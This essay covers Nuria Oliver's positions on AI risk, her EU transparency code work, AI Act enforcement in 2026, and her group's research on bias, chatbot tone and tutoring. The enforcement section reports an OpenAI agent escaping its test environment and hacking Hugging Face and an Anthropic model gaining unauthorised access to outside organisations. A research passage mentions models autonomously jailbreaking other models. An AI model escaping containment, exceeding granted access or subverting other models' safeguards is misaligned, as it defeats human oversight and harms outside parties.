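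Governments and foundations continued to address present harms after the letter. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which his successor revoked in 2025, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as dangerous capabilities. On 1 November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. The British government's AI Safety Summit, held the same week, gives more support to Oliver's fear. Three of its four round tables on risk were about catastrophic dangers, and only one was about democracy, rights and fairness.

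Hoes and Gilardi tested the distraction claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), which reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. Headlines about catastrophe made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which already concerned them more. On this evidence, the general claim looks wrong. But such experiments can't show how ministers or research funders divide their time and money, so a narrower claim about particular summits or budgets may still be right.

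### Who chooses the direction of AI

Oliver's last objection was to "false technological determinism", the belief that AI will develop in a certain way whatever people decide. She wrote that society had never agreed to the AI race, and that companies pursued it for profit and power while institutions failed to react in time. In La Tercera's interview *Nuria Oliver, experta en IA*, she called for citizens to mobilise against this determinism and said that very few people feel able to use the technology to solve their own problems.

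On this point she and the institute largely agreed. It had written that such decisions must not be left to unelected technology leaders, and its proposal for a pause assumed that people can stop. One phrase in the letter does support her criticism. The institute hoped to "give society a chance to adapt", whereas Oliver wants technology to adapt to people.

In explaining the race, Oliver stressed the companies' ambitions, while the Future of Life Institute believed that the companies would like a pause but feared losing ground to rivals. If the institute was right, a well-meaning company can't change course alone, and appeals to its ethics will achieve little without a law or an agreement that binds its competitors. That strengthens the argument for regulation, which both sides wanted. Despite their disagreement, in February 2024 Oliver joined an international panel on AI safety led by Bengio,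 as ELLIS Alicante's *Nuria Oliver se une al Panel Científico Internacional de Expertos en Seguridad* (2024) announced.

### Her claims about AI's intelligence

The danger of losing control of AI depends partly on what AI can do, and Oliver's account of its abilities soon became outdated. In her November 2025 article, she asked whether AI is more intelligent than humans and answered that it undoubtedly is not. She wrote that today's systems may beat the best human at chess, translation or producing plausible text, but that each can do only its own task and lacks common sense, a model of the world, emotions, consciousness and the ability to keep learning and adapt. She also wrote that the comparison with humans makes no sense, which is hard to reconcile with so definite an answer.

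The claim about single tasks was already wrong in 2025, when one chatbot could translate, write code and describe a photograph. Producing text is a single task only in a broad sense, since the text may be a contract, a computer program or a proof. In 2024, the AI Act had created a category for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks.

A year later the claim was much less accurate. In November 2026 three computer scientists published a deterministic linear-time algorithm for finding minimum spanning trees, the sets of links that connect every point in a network with the smallest total weight. This problem had been open for decades. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that the main ideas came from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, a general-purpose model, and that the three researchers verified, simplified and clarified them. On the same day,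 Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s.

GPT-6.2 Astra also did well on ARC-AGI-3, which tests the ability to adapt through unfamiliar interactive games. The games come without instructions, so players must discover the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, humans could solve every game and leading models scored under 1 per cent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes the foundation's results for November, which were 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on one adapted for OpenAI's models. Oliver's doubts about adaptation were reasonable when she wrote, but they no longer apply to the best systems. Her point about constant learning is harder to judge, because success in a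 game does not show that a model carries what it learned into its next task. Test scores also do not settle whether a system has emotions or is conscious.

The best models outperform almost everyone in research mathematics, so it is out of date to deny without qualification that AI is more intelligent than humans. Asserting it without qualification would require some way of weighing the ability to prove theorems against the experience of living in a body, which Oliver considers essential.

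None of this affects her view that people should judge AI by its effect on society, however impressive its performance. Her example is a warehouse where AI improves logistics but subjects workers to excessive surveillance, makes their jobs less secure and uses huge amounts of water and electricity. Whether that counts as progress is a question of values that building better models does not settle.

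Applying her standard still requires an accurate picture of what AI can do. Someone who believes that each system does only one task will underestimate how many jobs it could affect and how much damage it could cause. In 2026 several AI companies reported that their models had taken unintended actions on real computer systems. Those incidents did not come close to threatening humanity, but they make uncontrolled AI less hypothetical than it was in 2023. Anyone who judges AI by its social effects has to consider the chance of severe future harm as well as the harm people can already see.

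## Safety bodies and studies of AI's effects on people, 2024 to 2026

In February 2024, nine months after criticising the pause letter's focus on existential risk, Oliver joined the advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report. The report reviews the scientific evidence on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI and how to make it safer. The countries that attended the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley, England, in November 2023 asked for it. Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the pause letter, chairs the report.

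### The advisory panel

The panel has members from about 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. Many are government officials. A British government notice, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), lists Oliver as Spain's nominee. Members advise Bengio on the content and promote the findings in their own countries.

Rebeca de Miguel, head of operations at ELLIS Alicante, announced the appointment in *Nuria Oliver joins International Scientific Expert Advisory Panel on Advanced AI Safety*. The announcement contains no statement from Oliver. De Miguel calls the role "fully aligned" with the foundation's mission and mentions its work on fairness, transparency and privacy, but not Oliver's objections to the pause letter.

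Oliver also served on the panel for the 2026 edition. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists her and the other panel members as authors. According to the list of contributors (Bengio, 2026), the panel gave "technical feedback only" and endorses no particular policy, so her listing doesn't mean that she agrees with every finding. The independent experts who produced the report had full discretion over its content. They included Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan, who hold opposing views on extinction. The Future of Life Institute consulted Russell on its letter, while Narayanan has argued against making extinction an urgent priority.

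Her institute has also moved closer to the risk-focused safety agenda. ELLIS Alicante's *2025 Annual Report* lists *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, a paper by Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver about models that can, without human help, get other models to break their safety rules. In November 2025 one of her doctoral students began a project on the safety and reliability of large language models. Oliver's dispute with the letter was about priorities, and she did not have to change hers for either the panel or this research.

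### What the transparency chapter requires

Oliver had more direct influence on the Code of Practice, the voluntary EU code that helps providers of general-purpose AI models comply with the AI Act. In September 2024 the European Commission appointed her to lead the working group on transparency (ELLIS Alicante, 2024). Hundreds of people from AI companies, universities and civil society took part in the drafting. The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025, about three months later than planned.

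*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) sets out one commitment, to document each model. Oliver signed the chapter as co-chair and the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani as vice-chair. A provider must have the documentation ready when it puts a model on the EU market, update it as needed, and keep old versions for ten years after the model's release.

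Providers can use the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, which also specifies who may see each item. The main recipients are the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and "downstream providers", companies that build the model into their own products. National authorities can obtain some of the information through the AI Office. These are some of the entries:

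| Information | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture, in about 20 words | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of parameters | To two significant figures | As a range | As a range |
| Intended or restricted uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Types and sources of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the provider obtained and selected the data | Yes | Yes | No |
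| Methods for detecting bias in the data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Computation used for training | To two significant figures | As an order of magnitude | No |
| Energy used for training | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hardware and software needed to use the model | No | No | Yes |

Downstream providers receive their share of the documentation without having to ask. They can also request anything else they need to understand the model's abilities and limits or to comply with the law, and the model's provider normally has 14 days to answer. The AI Office sees the documentation only if it asks, and it must give a legal basis and a purpose and request only what is strictly necessary. All recipients must protect trade secrets.

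Two of the restricted entries, on bias in the training data and energy use, concern harms that Oliver has written about for years. A company that builds a hiring filter on a general-purpose model doesn't automatically learn how the provider looked for bias in the training data or how much energy the training used. The entry on bias also sets no minimum standard. It calls for a description of the methods used, "if any", so a provider that had done nothing could say so and still complete the form.

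The chapter exempts models released under a free and open-source licence if they meet the AI Act's conditions, which include publishing the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, the most advanced category. The exemption makes sense for technical details that anyone can examine, but the weights don't show how the developer chose the training data or how much energy it used.

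### The safety chapter and the companies' response

Other working groups, which dealt with identifying systemic risks, reducing them and managing them inside companies, drafted the chapter on safety and security. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that this chapter matters only to the few providers whose models carry systemic risk, while the chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models. The safety chapter requires those few providers to manage the dangers of their models, in addition to describing the models as Oliver's chapter requires.

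The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, which covers extreme risks, and not the chapters on transparency and copyright, which Oliver helped to write. It therefore has to show in some other way that it complies with the law on those two subjects.

Meta did not sign the code. In July 2025 its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. This was the best-known industry objection, and it was aimed at the whole code. It is weak against the transparency chapter, because legislators, not the working group, had decided that providers must document their models. In their introductory note, Oliver and Bommasani tie the chapter's three measures to specific articles and annexes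 of the Act and stress the limits on what the AI Office may request.

The chapter is more open to the criticism that it gives the public too little information. Providers must publish contact details for requests, but they are only "encouraged to consider" publishing the documentation. The Act separately requires them to publish a summary of the content used for training.

This is a modest result by the standard of FATEN, under which a system is transparent if a non-expert can easily understand it. The chapter reduces secrecy towards regulators and business customers, but it does little about users' lack of knowledge or the complexity of the models. A job applicant rejected by an AI system could read the entire form and still not know why, because the form describes how a provider made a model and doesn't explain particular answers.

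Oliver's group has worked separately on the problem of complexity. Julien Colin, one of her doctoral students, ran user studies on computer-vision models, which analyse images. According to ELLIS Alicante, people found features that the researchers had separated mathematically much easier to interpret than individual neurons. Such methods help specialists study a model, but they are still far from giving the rejected applicant a usable explanation.

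### Enforcement in late 2026

For its first year, the AI Office could not enforce the duties on general-purpose models. It gained that power on 2 August 2026, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. A separate law, the AI Omnibus, has postponed the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems, which include recruitment software. The EU is therefore enforcing its rules on general-purpose models before many of the rules that most directly address the discrimination Oliver warns about.

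Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August and now expects providers to have drafted the necessary documentation. The requests went to more than 30 companies and covered security and copyright, according to Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*.

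The first major case concerns a loss of control over AI. In the summer of 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, adds that the companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests on topics including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

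It is unclear whether the Act applies. Some lawyers argue that its research exemption puts testing outside the Office's authority. On 9 October the European Commission's panel of independent scientists held a special meeting about the loss of control over models, according to the Commission's *AI scientific panel* page. On 6 December Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal probes could open that month and lead to fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's yearly sales.

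Oliver's transparency chapter would be of limited use in this case, because its form has no entry for how a provider contains a model during testing. That belongs to the safety chapter, which covers the kind of danger she called "hypothetical" in 2023. But both chapters rely on a regulator's right to demand information from a company. If the lawyers are right about testing, regulators would learn little about what happens before release, even from complete documentation of finished models.

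Ordinary people also have a small role in enforcement. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes a tool for reporting suspected violations by providers of AI systems that the AI Office supervises, and secure channels for whistleblowers and downstream providers. In Spain, Fundación Banco Sabadell's *CV* (2025) lists Oliver as the only independent board member of AESIA, the national AI supervision agency.

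### Studies of bias

While the EU was writing and enforcing these rules, Oliver's group continued to test AI systems for harm. One study used 12,000 artificial faces to look at bias in favour of attractive people. ELLIS Alicante reports that image generators tended to associate attractiveness with unrelated qualities such as intelligence and trustworthiness. It also reports that programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph made more mistakes on faces rated less attractive, especially those of non-white women.

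The second finding matters for digital identity checks, where an error can lock someone out of a service. Anti-discrimination laws rarely mention looks, so an audit that covers only sex and race could miss part of the problem. But the study measured how programs treat artificial faces, and it did not measure how often real people are harmed as a result.

Another study, by Höltgen and Oliver, bears on the conflict in FATEN between privacy and fairness. They examined "fairness through unawareness", the practice of making predictions without using facts such as gender. Many specialists distrust it because proxies can reveal the same facts. Höltgen and Oliver found, in theory and in tests, that it can reduce discrimination without necessarily making predictions less accurate. They conclude that anyone who wants to use such facts in a prediction should have to justify doing so. The finding makes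 it easier to build a hiring filter that respects applicants' privacy, but it does not make the filter easier to audit.

### A chatbot's tone

*Mind the Style* (Derner, Kučera and colleagues, 2026), with Oliver as last author, examines the influence of a chatbot's tone, which is milder than the covert manipulation she fears. Participants imagined arriving at a railway station in a foreign capital without their phone or documents, and had to find their embassy on a map. Some got directions from NAVI, a chatbot built on ChatGPT, and were randomly assigned either a friendly, encouraging version or a direct version that kept its answers short. Both versions gave the same route. A control group clicked through written directions instead.

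Users of the friendly version were significantly more satisfied with the communication than users of the direct one and did better at finding the embassy, though the control group did best. The researchers found no significant evidence that tone affected men and women differently, and users adapted their language only slightly to the chatbot's.

The friendly version also repeated instructions when a user seemed confused, so its advantage over the direct version may have come partly from extra help. The comparison with written directions is harder to interpret because the researchers had told NAVI to reveal the route one step at a time, and they included the control group mainly to check that the task worked. Even so, the result illustrates why Oliver wants to judge AI by its effects on people. A company that measured only satisfaction would choose the friendly chatbot and would not learn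 that written directions worked better.

Participants knew that NAVI was a chatbot, though the researchers did not tell them which version they had. Nobody tried to change their opinions or votes, so the experiment neither supports nor weakens Oliver's claims about covert influence on elections.

### AI tutors and lost skills

Oliver's group has also addressed her worry that reliance on AI erodes people's skills. In July 2025, Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, including Oliver, presented *Do AI tutors empower or enslave learners?*, a conceptual paper that warns against indiscriminate use of chatbots in education.

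The group is developing an alternative called Maike, a chatbot that would teach by asking questions instead of supplying answers. ELLIS Alicante plans to compare it with ordinary chatbots and traditional teaching, and to measure students' reasoning, memory, engagement and critical thinking. In 2025 Favero's team won an international competition for software that generates critical questions about a text. The prize shows that the software can produce good questions, but the planned comparison is needed to establish whether students learn from them. Researchers would have to follow students for years and test them without a chatbot to find out whether long reliance on AI weakens their writing or thinking.
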